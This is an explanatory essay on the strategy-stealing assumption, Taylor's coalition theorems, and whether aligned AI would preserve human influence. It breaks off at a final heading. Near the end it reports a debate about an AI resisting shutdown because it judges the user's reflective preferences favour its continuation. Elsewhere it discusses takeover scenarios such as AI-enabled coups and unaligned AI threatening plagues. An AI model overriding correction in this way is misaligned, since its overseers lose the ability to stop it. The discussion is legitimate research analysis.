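# Strategy-stealing and whether aligned AI would preserve the balance of human influence

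## The claim that aligned AI would keep everyone's share of influence

The strategy-stealing assumption is a premise in arguments about the long-run future of artificial intelligence. It concerns whether humans could compete successfully for influence against AI systems that do not share their aims. The standard statement is in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to get AI systems to do what people want. Christiano imagines a world in which AI that works for no human controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving things that humans like.

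That hope rests on dividing the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and assuming that each group is as good as the AI at acquiring influence. There is then no reason to expect any of the hundred contestants to do better than another, so each can expect 1% of the total influence, and the 99 human groups together can expect 99%. Christiano takes this step from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which proves a version of it for coalitions that contain a majority of the players.

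The argument depends on humans being able to match the AI at acquiring influence. This is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. In the opening case, size refers to resources, not the number of people.

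### Unaligned AI and flexible influence

A year earlier, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano had defined an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This is called intent alignment, or single-single alignment when there is one AI and one user. Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misread an instruction, or buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges, and still count as aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill.

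An unaligned AI is one that is trying to do something else. The stock example, which Christiano used in an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), is a system that works towards a far future with a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish.

The definition doesn't require the operator to wish other people well. If the operator is a general planning a coup, an AI that sincerely tries to carry out the plan is intent aligned.

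Flexible influence means resources and power that people can decide how to use later. Money is the clearest example, whereas a factory that can only make paperclips gives its owner influence that serves a single goal. Christiano asks for flexible influence because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. This makes the assumption stronger than it first looks, because a plan for filling the universe with paperclips must have a counterpart that yields about as much power and leaves the choice of purpose open. In a comment under the essay, Christiano described the kind of instructions a user might give. The user would tell the AI to make money, and then to make sure that the user stays in control of the resulting company and its profits, rather than tell it to start a car company because car companies are profitable.

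An aligned AI can copy much of what an unaligned AI might do to get ahead. For example, it can gather resources in exactly the same way, and the only difference is who ends up with them. Other strategies are harder to copy, and Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, the first being that people learn to build smart AI but never learn to align it. He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. A large majority can also stop a minority from doing something bad without copying its strategy.

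The assumption interests Christiano because it reduces what alignment research has to achieve. Researchers would only need to build an AI that gathers influence for its owner as well as an unaligned AI gathers it for itself. The AI would not need to be able to identify a good future, because people who had kept their power could work out what one looks like in their own time.

### Where the name comes from

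The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, traditionally 11 by 11, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain. Stones never move once placed. A draw is impossible because exactly one player has a chain when the board is full. One of the players must therefore have a winning strategy, a plan that wins against every reply. A proof from about 1949, usually credited to the mathematician John Nash, shows that the second player cannot have one.

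Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone on any cell, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if she had moved second. If the strategy ever called for the cell her spare stone occupies, she would place another stone at random and carry on. An extra stone of her own is never a disadvantage in Hex, so she would win too. Both players cannot win the same game, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy, and the first player must be the one who has it.

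The symmetry carries over to AI. If two players are in equally good positions and have the same moves available, neither can have a plan that is guaranteed to put it ahead of the other.

Most other features of Hex don't carry over to the contest for the future. Hex has two players who take turns and one winner, while the contest for the future has many players who act at the same time and end up with shares. Anyone can check the symmetry in Hex by reading the rules, but the symmetry between a group of humans and an AI is a guess about the world. Even a small asymmetry can defeat the argument, as it does in Go. Go allows a player to pass, so the first player could pass and take over any winning plan that the second player had. Since the 1930s, however, the second player has typically received compensation points, so the argument no longer works. An AI that is immune to the plagues that kill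 people would have an advantage roughly like those points.

Another difference is that the stolen plan in Hex turns out not to exist, so nobody carries it out, and the proof doesn't show how the first player should play. The argument about AI concerns plans that do exist and that humans must be able to find and carry out. Taylor therefore notes that a coalition must know something about its rivals' strategies before it can copy them.

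In the discussion under Christiano's essay, the writer Wei Dai complained that the name "strategy-stealing assumption" is misleading. He said that "stealing" makes some readers think of theft, and that "assumption" suggests a proposition to take as true and reason from, when the larger project is to make it true. Christiano replied that the phrase meant something one assumes for the sake of an argument, and agreed that the research goal could use a better name.

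### Humanity against AI, and humans against one another

Christiano's argument is about humanity as a whole competing with unaligned AI. A wider claim, about competition between human groups, has since grown out of it. This share-preservation claim is that if AI is aligned, each group keeps roughly its present share of influence. The argument is that humans own the capital today, and each owner will have an AI that faithfully pursues the owner's interests. Because AI labour is cheap, even small owners will get very good service. Nobody then has a plan that the others cannot match, so shares stay about the same, at least among people who save rather than spend everything.

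The first claim can be true while the second is false, though people often conflate them. Suppose that, of the 99 human groups with 1% each, the owners of one company grow to 90% while the other 98 groups shrink to 9% between them. Humanity still holds 99%, which fully satisfies the hope Christiano began with, even though nearly everyone has lost most of their share.

Christiano also points out that "a majority can steal strategies from a minority, but not the other way around". In the essay's example, a person prefers to collaborate with people who share their values, and a rival can copy this strategy only if the rival's values are at least as common. This asymmetry favours humanity in a contest with a small amount of unaligned AI, because humanity is the majority. In a contest among humans, however, almost every group is a minority. A large bloc can split itself into parts and copy whatever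 a small group does, but a small country cannot copy a strategy that begins with spending a trillion dollars on data centres.

Another gap in the argument is that Christiano's 99% is a share "in expectation". Suppose the hundred equal contestants are in a race where the winner takes everything. Each has a 1% chance of winning, so each still expects 1% of the influence and humanity expects 99%. But one contestant is certain to end up controlling the whole future, and in 99 cases out of 100 it is a single human group. The symmetry argument determines what each group can expect on average, but not how evenly influence ends up spread, which is what people who worry about human power struggles care about.

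Even if the share-preservation claim held, it would not guarantee fairness, because today's inequalities would persist and a family that owns nothing would still own nothing. People could also keep their influence and use it badly. In the same discussion, Dai observed that people, including Christiano, slid between a narrow assumption about capturing influence and a stronger one that the captured influence also leads to an acceptable outcome. Christiano was worried about a similar problem, people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

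### The hope about advice

A group can keep the same share of influence while the world gets worse. If every country arms at the same pace, for example, each may keep its relative position while all become less safe. People who expect aligned AI to leave humans in charge therefore tend to hope that it will also give them good advice.

An AI adviser is an aligned AI that tells a person or institution what it expects to happen and what they could do about it. Suppose a company's board asks its adviser where the present course leads, and the adviser answers that in ten years the board will have no real control over the company. The adviser can then suggest ways to prevent this, which may include agreements with other boards whose advisers have given the same warning. An AI representative also acts and bargains on a person's behalf. If such help is cheap and good, a disaster that nobody wants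 should be unlikely, because people with the power to prevent it could have asked about it at every stage. This depends on whether they ask in time, listen, and can follow the advice without losing too much to rivals who are in a hurry.

### Two feared outcomes

The first outcome that aligned AI might fail to prevent is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them. For example, a government that lives on taxes from its citizens' wages has good reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI firms came to pay nearly all the tax over some decades, the government would lose less each year by ignoring its citizens, even if elections went on as before and nobody seized power.

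Power concentration means that a small group of humans gains far more power than everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes military and government leaders who replace their human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. Leaders who plan a coup now need human supporters, but these leaders would not. The AI systems could be perfectly intent aligned, meaning that they try to do what their operators want, and still help those operators seize power.

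Most people lose influence in both a coup and a gradual disempowerment, but a coup leaves some humans in power, while gradual disempowerment may leave none. Tom Davidson separates the two in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). His personal guess is that the gradual kind is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Dean Ball treats both as concentration of power in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), the opening post on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, and warns that humans can be on their way to disempowerment even while they still vote.

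### The positions

Christiano thinks strategy-stealing is strictly false but close enough to true to reason with. Those who are optimistic about AI advice argue that people with aligned AI would foresee a loss of power and, out of self-interest, refuse the arrangements that lead to it. Critics reply that ordinary people have had influence because economies and states needed their work, and that copying a strategy does little for a group whose main asset has lost its value. Ball adds that rulers have also always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and that automated forces may end that dependence.

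Some people who think aligned AI would preserve everyone's share of influence argue that owning capital can replace work as a source of influence. Others would rely on personal AI representatives, which sceptics expect to fall short when everybody would gain from cooperating but anyone who went first would lose out. People also disagree about whether concentration of power is a separate problem from alignment. One possible view is that solving alignment would leave only human power grabs to deal with, and that these are manageable. Ball's team instead works from the judgement that concentration of power is the largest and most serious risk in the long run.

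## The coalition theorem behind the argument and its five premises

Christiano uses Taylor's theorem to infer that 99% of resources yields 99% of influence. The theorem concerns games in which players compete for shares of a fixed total, and its proof needs only a little arithmetic. The theorem guarantees a large majority roughly its proportional share but makes no guarantee to a minority, so it can't establish the share-preservation claim on its own.

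### Symmetric unit-sum games

In a unit-sum game, each of n players picks an action from the same list, and their choices together determine each player's share. No share is negative, and the shares add up to one. They may also depend on an unknown fact about the world, which Taylor calls X. Player i receives sᵢ(X, a₁, …, aₙ), where a₁ to aₙ are the players' actions.

The unknown fact comes from a puzzle in Taylor's preceding post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years. Nobody knows which, and people disagree in ways that argument can't settle. Those who expect green buy solar panels that absorb green light, and the rest buy panels that absorb blue. An AI buying panels for a user with no opinion can copy the overall split. If 60% of all panels absorb green, the AI puts 60% of the user's budget into green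 panels and 40% into blue ones. A user with 1% of the world's panel budget then produces 1% of the energy whichever colour the sun turns.

Taylor thinks the same approach would work for disagreements about how much the far future matters or which parts of the universe are best to settle. The AI would work out what kinds of power its rivals are seeking and acquire the same mix for its user. The theorems make this idea precise, which is why Taylor wants guarantees that hold for every value of X.

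A game is symmetric if, whenever two players swap actions, they also swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, proves that this is equivalent to requiring shares to follow actions under every possible reshuffling of the players. Ham illustrates a weaker kind of fairness with three players sitting in a circle, who don't mind if everyone moves round one place but do mind if two of them swap seats. Taylor's proof relies on the stronger kind because it exchanges whole groups of players.

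Taylor's printed formula for symmetry has its indices the wrong way round. Ham finds the same error in a 1986 economics paper by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, and proves that with three or more players the faulty condition makes everyone's payoff identical. In a unit-sum game with n players, each would then receive 1/n whatever anyone did. Taylor's own example game doesn't have this property, so Taylor must have meant the ordinary definition of symmetry.

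A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is a probability distribution over their joint actions, so the members can toss a coin and all act on the result. Separate coalitions randomize independently. The theorems concern the total share that a coalition can expect.

Since shares always add up to one, the model measures only relative position. Taylor cares mainly about relative power because Taylor expects humans' share of the universe to roughly match their share of power when space settlement begins, unless a catastrophe such as a severe nuclear winter prevents settlement. But the model leaves out threats to destroy things, which work on people who care how much is left.

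### Why a large majority keeps its share

Christiano uses Taylor's Theorem 2. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one, and knows every other player's policy. The coalition then has a policy that gives it at least (k−1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever the value of X. The proof takes five steps.

1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as a single rival with m members. The rival has at most 1/k of the players, so n is at least km, and the coalition has at least (k−1)m members.
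2. Divide the coalition into k−1 groups of m members each. Any players left over take some arbitrary action.
3. Have each group draw its actions from the rival's own probability distribution, independently of the other groups, with each member playing the part of one member of the rival.
4. There are now k groups of m players that behave in statistically identical ways. If any of them changed places with the rival, nothing about the situation would differ, so by symmetry all k groups have the same expected share. Call it E.
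5. The k groups together cannot have more than everything, so kE is at most 1 and E is at most 1/k. The rival gets E, and the coalition gets the rest, which is at least (k−1)/k.

In Christiano's opening case, k = 100. With 1,000 players, for example, the rival has ten and the coalition has 990, which it splits into 99 groups of ten. If the rival tosses a coin to choose between a cautious plan and a gamble, each group tosses its own coin to make the same choice. Some groups will end up with more than others, but the rival and the 99 groups all have the same prospects beforehand. The rival therefore expects at most 1% and the coalition at least 99%.

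The result doesn't depend on how good the rival's plan is. If the plan is bad, the 99 groups that copy it make the same mistakes, so they don't fall behind the rival.

The guarantee rises in jumps because k has to be a whole number. A coalition with 60% of the players qualifies only for k = 2, which guarantees it 50%. Qualifying for k = 3 would require two thirds of the players. A coalition with less than half of the players doesn't qualify for any k, so the theorem gives it no guarantee.

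### How a majority can take nearly everything

Taylor's Theorem 1 rules out a general guarantee for minorities. For any number of players and any ε above zero, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every majority coalition can get at least 1−ε of the shares in expectation.

Taylor proves this with a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to k, where k is at least 1/ε. Those who picked the most popular number split the whole prize equally, and the rest get nothing. The lower number wins a tie. A majority coalition can draw a number at random, keep it secret and have all its members pick it, which guarantees that it is the most popular. An outsider has a 1/k chance of picking the same number, and would then get at most 2/n, because more than half of the n players are sharing the prize. There are at most n/2 outsiders, so their combined expected share is at most 1/k, which is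 at most ε.

Suppose there are 100 players and 100 numbers, and 60 of the players form an alliance that draws 37. The other 40 players do best to spread out over 40 different numbers, which gives them a 40% chance that one of them has picked 37. That player would get 1/61 of the total. The outsiders, who are 40% of the players, can therefore expect about 0.66% of the total between them, and the alliance can expect the remaining 99.34%.

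The alliance's plan works very well for its 60 players but would be nearly worthless to the 40 outsiders. If the outsiders also drew a secret number and all picked it, they would get something only if the two draws matched, which happens one time in a hundred. All 100 players would then share equally and the outsiders would get 40%, so copying the plan gives them an expected 0.4%, less than they would get by spreading out.

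The game is still symmetric, since everyone chooses from the same hundred numbers and any 60 players could have formed the alliance. Yet not every group keeps its share, so symmetry alone can't guarantee that every group would in the real world. Anyone who believes every group would needs another reason to think that large blocs won't form, or that their members would gain little by combining. A loose analogy is a group of large firms that privately agrees on a technical standard and leaves everyone else with incompatible equipment.

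Members of the alliance aren't safe either. An alliance of 51 would win just as surely as one of 60, and each member would get about 1/51 of the total instead of 1/60, so any 51 members have a reason to drop the other nine.

### A majority that loses ground

Theorem 2 guarantees only 50% to a coalition with 60% of the players, and no better proof could raise this to 60%. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, showed this with an example he found while thinking about Taylor's result. A reader of his post suggested the simple version with five players.

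Five players each pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more common colour pays 1, and those who picked the less common colour split the money equally. Two players form a pair, and one picks red while the other picks blue. The remaining three form a trio and may see the pair's choices before making their own.

If the whole trio picks blue, there are four blues and one red. The four blues pay 1 each and the red player, who belongs to the pair, collects 4, so the trio loses 3. If two of the trio pick blue and one picks red, three blues pay 1 each and two reds collect 1.5 each. The trio pays 2 and collects 1.5, a loss of 0.5. The figures are the same with the colours reversed, so the trio loses at least 0.5 whatever it picks.

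Adding 1 to each player's result and dividing by five turns the results into shares that are never negative and total one. The trio's share is (3 − 1/2)/5, which is exactly 50%. So 60% of the players get 50% of the total even when they know precisely what their rivals are doing. The bound in Theorem 2 is therefore sharp, meaning that nobody can improve it without further assumptions about the game.

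Two members of the trio can copy the pair by picking one colour each, and they do as well as the pair does. But the third has no partner, and whichever colour she joins becomes the larger group. Armstrong points out that the other two could form their own pair and refuse to share their winnings with her. Each pair would then have half of the shares, and she would have nothing.

With seven players the advantage can go the other way. A bloc of four splits into two pairs and wins 2/3 against a bloc of three, which now has the odd player. With more colours, a minority can get much more than its proportional share. If ten players each take a different one of ten colours, they can hold a bloc of 19 to half of the shares, although the 19 are about 66% of the players.

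This hardly affects Christiano's opening case. When the rival is very small, a tiny fraction of all players is left over after the majority splits into groups. For a coalition with about 99% of the players, the guarantee falls short of its proportional share by at most about a hundredth of a percentage point. The shortfall can be large in contests between human blocs of similar size.

### What a majority has to know before it can copy

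The majority in Theorem 2 has to know the rival's options and how likely each one is, but not which way the rival's coin will land. In a real contest, the majority may learn of a plan only by watching it succeed, which is too late if the plan was a surprise attack. The theorem also assumes that the rival knows no more about X than anyone else does. A company that had secretly found out the colour of the future sun would have an advantage that the proof doesn't cover.

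Taylor also notes that it is probably easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse. In the number game, 60 people have to keep one secret. If a single member tells the outsiders that the number is 37, all 40 of them can pick it too and collect their 40%. Such leaks make the extreme result of Theorem 1 less likely. Theorem 2 doesn't have this weakness, because the majority has no common secret. Each of its groups, like the rival, only has to keep a secret among m people.

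Another difficulty, which Taylor considers a major problem, is that an action in the model means the same thing whoever takes it. In real life, the best way to gain resources depends on where one is and what one already has. A firm that owns a copper mine might get rich by building a smelter next to it. A group that owns farmland can't copy that plan, but it could copy a more general one, such as processing its raw material before selling it. Taylor suggests that the actions in the model should stand for general recipes, which each player applies to its own situation. But it isn't obvious how to work out the recipe from a rival's behaviour, and Taylor leaves this open.

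### The five premises

Unlike the players in these games, groups of people are not interchangeable. One way to apply the mathematics to them is to count each unit of resources, say a million dollars, as one player, and each human group as a coalition of these players. A group with 7% of all resources then has 7 of every 100 players. If all the units act independently and follow the same policy, symmetry gives each the same expected share, so the group can expect 7% of the total. For this to describe the world after automation, at least five premises have to hold.

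1. Alignment: each group can get AI that does what it wants. If a group's AI works towards something else, the group's resources are in the game but the group itself is not.

2. Equal access: each group gets equally capable AI for each unit of resources it holds. Taylor's players all choose from one list of actions. A group with weaker AI has a shorter list, as would happen if companies and states kept the best systems for themselves.

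3. Lasting assets: whatever gives a group influence now still gives it influence after automation. Suppose that workers and investors each have 50 units of influence today, and that 40 of the workers' units come from their labour. If labour becomes worthless, the workers have 10 units against the investors' 50, or about 17% of the total. Nobody has outplayed them, and they may have had excellent AI throughout.

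4. Copying: what works for one group works for another of the same size. This is the symmetry condition, which an AI immune to human plagues would break.

5. Use: groups do use their AI to keep their influence. Taylor proves that a good policy exists, but people still have to adopt it. A family that asks its AI only for help with holidays and homework, and spends everything it earns, will lose ground to one that saves and invests.

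The premises are largely independent. Solving alignment completely, for example, would secure the first but do nothing to stop wages from collapsing.

The five premises together do not prove that shares stay the same. They put groups of equal size on equal terms as long as each acts separately. The outsiders in the number game could satisfy all five and still end up with less than 1% because 60 other players had combined. The share-preservation claim therefore also depends on something that keeps large blocs from combining against the rest, such as law, mutual dependence or the difficulty of holding an alliance together.

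### The majority backstop

Christiano also makes a separate claim, the majority backstop, that a large majority can stop a minority without copying it. Suppose an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources starts to build a weapon that humans cannot build, or would refuse to. Copying has failed, but the people who control the other 99% can still cut off the AI's electricity or seize its computers. To succeed, they have to notice the threat, agree on what to do and act before the weapon is ready.

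The backstop does little to support the share-preservation claim, because a majority that can shut down a dangerous minority can also take the property of a harmless one. Which group is the majority also depends on whether one counts people or resources. If 5% of people own 60% of all resources, they are the majority in a contest decided by resources, and they could stop the other 95%.

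## The case that strategy-stealing is close enough to true

Taylor's theorem shows that a group with nearly all the resources gets nearly all the influence, provided it can copy what its rivals do. Whether humans with aligned AI could copy their rivals is an empirical question, which Christiano discusses in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He gives a short argument that they could and a much longer list of reasons they might not.

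### Why resources might decide the outcome

People today have different preferences and different amounts of influence. Christiano thinks that how the long run turns out depends roughly on which outcomes are possible and how much weight each set of preferences gets in choosing among them.

He doubts that present decisions do much to change what is possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Settling space sooner would secure more resources, but only slightly more, because human decisions shift the date by decades and astronomical change takes billions of years. The exception is extinction, which would remove nearly every outcome that people want.

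Christiano expects groups with different preferences to eventually approach efficient outcomes, where no change would benefit everyone. Suppose one group wants forests but owns good farmland, while another wants farms but owns woodland. Both gain by swapping, and they have a reason to keep trading until no such swaps are left. After that, one group can get more only if the other gets less, so the contest resembles Taylor's unit-sum games.

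Wei Dai objected that this amounts to assuming coordination is easy, at least in the long run, and cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. Christiano had already conceded that bargaining might fail.

If the weights decide the outcome, it matters where they come from. Today much of that weight comes from resources, which look like the easiest kind of influence to copy. An aligned AI can trade, invent and build exactly as an unaligned one would, with the money going to different people. Other kinds of influence are harder to copy. A parliament with obscure rules, for example, might allow a manoeuvre that helps one set of values and has no counterpart for any other. For copying to work, the losing side would then need the option of setting up a different parliament, and Christiano isn't sure that even this would be enough.

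He admits there is no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and looks for ways it could fail, adding that someone who found enough of them might stop treating it as a default.

### Alignment, generations and institutions

Christiano worries most about a failure in which people learn to build smart AI but not to align it. If every smart AI ends up with the goal of making paperclips, building one helps only people who want paperclips.

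Values also change from one generation to the next. Christiano thinks this is the most important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to act on them, while one who trusted later generations to be wiser only had to wait and keep civilisation from doing anything rash.

Christiano is perhaps ten times less worried about values drifting as one generation hands over to the next than about other kinds of value drift. His own values come from a long series of such handovers, so he is inclined to give later generations the same opportunity. In 2019 he also saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, which would make any further handover between generations optional. He is more uneasy about people whose values have been changed by genetic engineering, which could happen if AI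 develops slowly.

Institutions can have their own agendas too. Some aims, such as those that resemble short-term targets, may be easier to build an effective organisation around than others. Those aims would then have an advantage that people with different values can't copy. Christiano calls this a real problem but a smaller one than AI alignment, because he thinks institutions are considerably weaker than humans at pursuing their own ends.

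A company with 10,000 people may be much smarter than any one person, but Christiano attributes this mostly to its alliance with its employees and shareholders, and most of its influence goes into their wages and dividends. He thinks companies behave antisocially because plenty of influential people want them to make more money. Bureaucracies can drift further from what anybody wants, but they are bad at defending themselves and acquiring resources.

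### Humans who are easy to kill or persuade

An aligned AI may need to keep its users alive, since they want to live and haven't yet worked out what they want it to do in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips doesn't need to keep anyone alive, so it can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people rely on. But machines rely on complex infrastructure of their own, so the paperclip AI could be the more vulnerable side. As an extreme measure, Christiano suggests storing people and reviving them later. He thinks this would work, though most people would hate it, and that it almost certainly won't be needed.

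A rival can disable an AI of this kind without killing anyone. If the AI does whatever Paul wants, the rival can change what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by speaking to other people only in tightly controlled settings, but Christiano expects people to find this a much greater burden than hiding from physical danger.

Persuasion could also favour some values over others even if nobody targets anyone else's AI. Christiano imagines that it might be easier to convince people to make the universe as complex as possible than to do something subtler. People who already wanted a complex universe could then spread that ideology, and nobody else would have an equally good plan. He ranks this problem above the fragility of individual users because it matters even before AI becomes powerful. He is happy for good arguments to change people's minds, but not for a computer to search through every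 possible argument until it finds one that works.

If AI makes every cause more persuasive to the same degree, the strategy-stealing assumption still holds, because each side can copy the others.

### Threats, recklessness and coordination

Taylor's theorem assumes a fixed total, but a player willing to destroy part of it has further options. Suppose 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. Christiano points out that the 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If the majority believes the threat, giving up half is better than losing everything. The majority can't credibly make the same threat, since it would be risking 99% of the world to gain the last 1%. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is, but he can imagine it being "a big deal".

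A reckless group could also gain by using productive technologies that might kill everyone. Christiano is less concerned about this, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Few people are trying to kill everyone, but he thinks there are enough of them that accidents are not the greater danger. Dai pointed out that the list omitted people who want everyone dead. Christiano agreed that they have an advantage and may deserve a separate entry.

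Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, added that small groups have less reason to contribute to things that benefit everybody. If avoiding a dangerous technology slows growth, a group with 1% of the world's resources can use the technology anyway and rely on the groups with the other 99% to avoid it. The small group adds only a little to the total risk and grows faster than the others.

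Unaligned AIs might also find it easier to cooperate. If their goals are simple enough to write down, they can merge them into an explicit compromise and work together very efficiently. Humans who don't yet know what they want can't do this, so they may fail to form 99 coalitions that work equally well. Christiano thinks humans have adequate substitutes. They can divide what a joint venture earns, or let members vote to overrule certain uses of it. They can also hold lotteries. Ten people with 0.1% of all resources each could draw lots for the combined 1%. Each person's expected share is still 0.1%, and the winner has enough to compete.

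The lottery leaves nine of the ten with nothing, which may be acceptable to people who care about humanity's total, or who have agreed beforehand on what the winner will do.

Christiano's list also includes the possibility that much of humanity's influence runs through simulations of civilisations like ours. He mostly sets this aside because he sees no obvious way it would break strategy-stealing.

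### People who care about more than the future

The last failure on Christiano's list is that people want things other than influence over the long-term future. Suppose the unaligned AI invests its whole 1% in the future, while humans invest only a tenth of their 99%, or 9.9%. The AI then holds 1% of the 10.9% invested, a share of about 9% (Christiano rounds it to 10%), and humans hold about 91%.

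He regards this as a one-time loss. If both sides earn the same return from then on, each side's share of the total stays the same. The majority might recover some of the loss by taxing savers.

However, the loss happens only once if humans leave their tenth alone. Suppose instead that both sides start with everything invested at 5% a year, but humans spend enough of their income that their wealth grows by only 4%. If the AI starts with 1% of the wealth and humans with 99%, the AI catches up after about 480 years.

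Differences in saving matter even more between human groups. If two groups each hold half of all resources, and one invests everything while the other invests a tenth, they end up with about 91% and 9% of the invested total. Humanity's share is intact, but one group has lost most of its influence. The groups that save least often have the least to spare.

Dai thought Christiano was too quick to accept even a one-time loss. On reflection, people might wish they had given the long term far more weight from the start, in which case the loss could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value.

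People may also object to some ways of getting rich. Christiano concedes that an agent without such scruples could pull ahead, and that strong scruples probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this worry in the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). The most competitive strategy might involve so much suffering or tyranny that good people would refuse to use it. Agents who don't stop to reflect might also beat those who do, even while making mistakes by their own standards.

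Carlsmith is most troubled by what he calls "locust-like" values. A paperclip maximizer gathers resources to make something, so it avoids waste, but a locust only wants to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and nobody with a use for the galaxy would want to copy that.

Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from an ordinary arms race, in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so would benefit from an agreement that each can trust. A locust wants to burn resources, so it has no reason to sign. Whether locusts would win depends on the physics of settling space. One commenter on the talk estimated that there is about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage there, and that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people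 are about space warfare. He thinks the best futures would require limits on competition, even though the power to enforce them is itself frightening.

### What the list leaves out

Christiano's list of eleven failures does not include humans no longer being needed. He expects machines to take over most decisions, but he mentions this only as a reason to worry less about drift between generations.

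The omission makes sense if influence depends on who directs the work rather than who does it. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a parent who hires a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parent's values determine its purpose. He is certain that human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough, but human values might still compete if everyone had an AI that earned money and fought on their behalf, then handed over the proceeds. He finds this picture strange and doubtful in many ways, but it is roughly what strategy-stealing requires.

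On this view, a person who loses a job loses income but can keep their influence by owning things. This doesn't help people who own very little much. Christiano's opening case hardly accounts for them, because he counts resources and assumes humans start with 99% of the total.

Christiano's reason for not fearing companies also depends partly on their need for people. He relies on an alliance of shareholders and employees, and a company run entirely by AI has no employees and pays no wages. Shareholders would still have a claim on its profits, but workers would have no labor to withhold. Critics of the share-preservation claim have made this loss central to their case.

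### Whether an obedient AI can match a ruthless planner

Dai also doubted that an AI could obey its user and still compete with one that obeys nobody. In a comment on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Dai argued that people overlook important things and can't follow complicated plans. An AI that respects its user's mistakes will therefore do much worse than one that understands the user's real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. Unaligned AIs would also be looking for mistakes to exploit.

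Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human player may know that the opponent is gaining better positions but be unable to stop it. The only remedy is to let another AI choose every move, with winning as its sole aim.

Christiano replied that an aligned AI can match a rival's plan even if the plan is secret. It can use whatever procedure the rival used to find the plan, with the same knowledge about how to gain influence. The user only has to want something broad, such as useful resources and continued control over them.

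But users often can't tell whether they are in control, or which resources will turn out to matter. Christiano therefore has in mind their preferences on reflection, roughly what they would want if they understood more and had time to think. Suppose a user sees no point in buying an obscure mineral that every rival is buying. If the AI predicts that she would want it once she understood its uses, buying it serves her preferences in this sense.

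This helps the AI compete, but it makes the user's control less direct. Researchers usually call an AI corrigible if it allows people to correct it or shut it down. Dai pointed out that an AI might conclude that its user, on reflection, would want it to keep running, and then resist when she tries to shut it down. Issa Rice expected that present users would often be unhappy with what their reflective selves would choose, since the point of reflection is that people change their minds.

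Christiano answered that an AI with a good enough understanding of humans should be right on average when it decides not to accept correction. He added that designers might still want to enforce corrigibility in all cases, as a safeguard against error. That seems wise, but it brings back Dai's original objection, because the AI would then sometimes carry out a mistaken order while its rivals did not.

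An actor that keeps its AI aligned or keeps humans in control becomes less competitive with its rivals. Christiano and Dai never agreed on how much less. If the loss is small and happens only once, a 99% majority can absorb it. A loss that recurs with every decision could add up, like the yearly spending in the savings example.

### An AI that is equally good at every goal

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger tried to turn strategy-stealing into a property one could check in a single AI. His post *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020) starts with a way to measure how well an AI pursues a goal.

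Hubinger defines an AI's optimization power for a goal as −log₂ q, where q is the top fraction of the AI's possible courses of action from which a random pick would do as well as the AI. The courses of action are ranked by how well they serve the goal, and simpler ones take up a larger share of the ranking. An AI that matches a random pick from the top 1/1,024 has 10 bits of optimization power, and one that matches a random pick from the top 1/1,048,576 has 20.

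Because the measure depends on rank, it makes hard goals and easy goals comparable. A method of training AI is compatible with strategy-stealing if it produces about the same number of bits of optimization power for every goal that people might want the AI to pursue, so that the standard deviation across those goals is small.

Hubinger illustrates the danger with an AI that sincerely tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it to do. Pichai wants the company to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. Suppose the AI has 20 bits for profit and only 10 for the state of the world. Pichai might give it a lot of power in order to make money, without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. Or he might see the problem but have no choice, because Google has to compete with companies that use similar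 systems.

An AI can therefore be intent aligned and still shift influence towards whatever is easy to measure. Hubinger thought that the training methods of 2020 had this bias. His test also applies to a world with only one powerful AI, unlike Christiano's picture of a hundred contestants.

Passing the test would establish less than Christiano needs, though. An AI that was equally bad at everything would pass. So would one that a single company kept for itself, since the test compares goals and not the people who have them. The test therefore addresses part of the alignment premise but not equal access.

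### If attack is easier than defence

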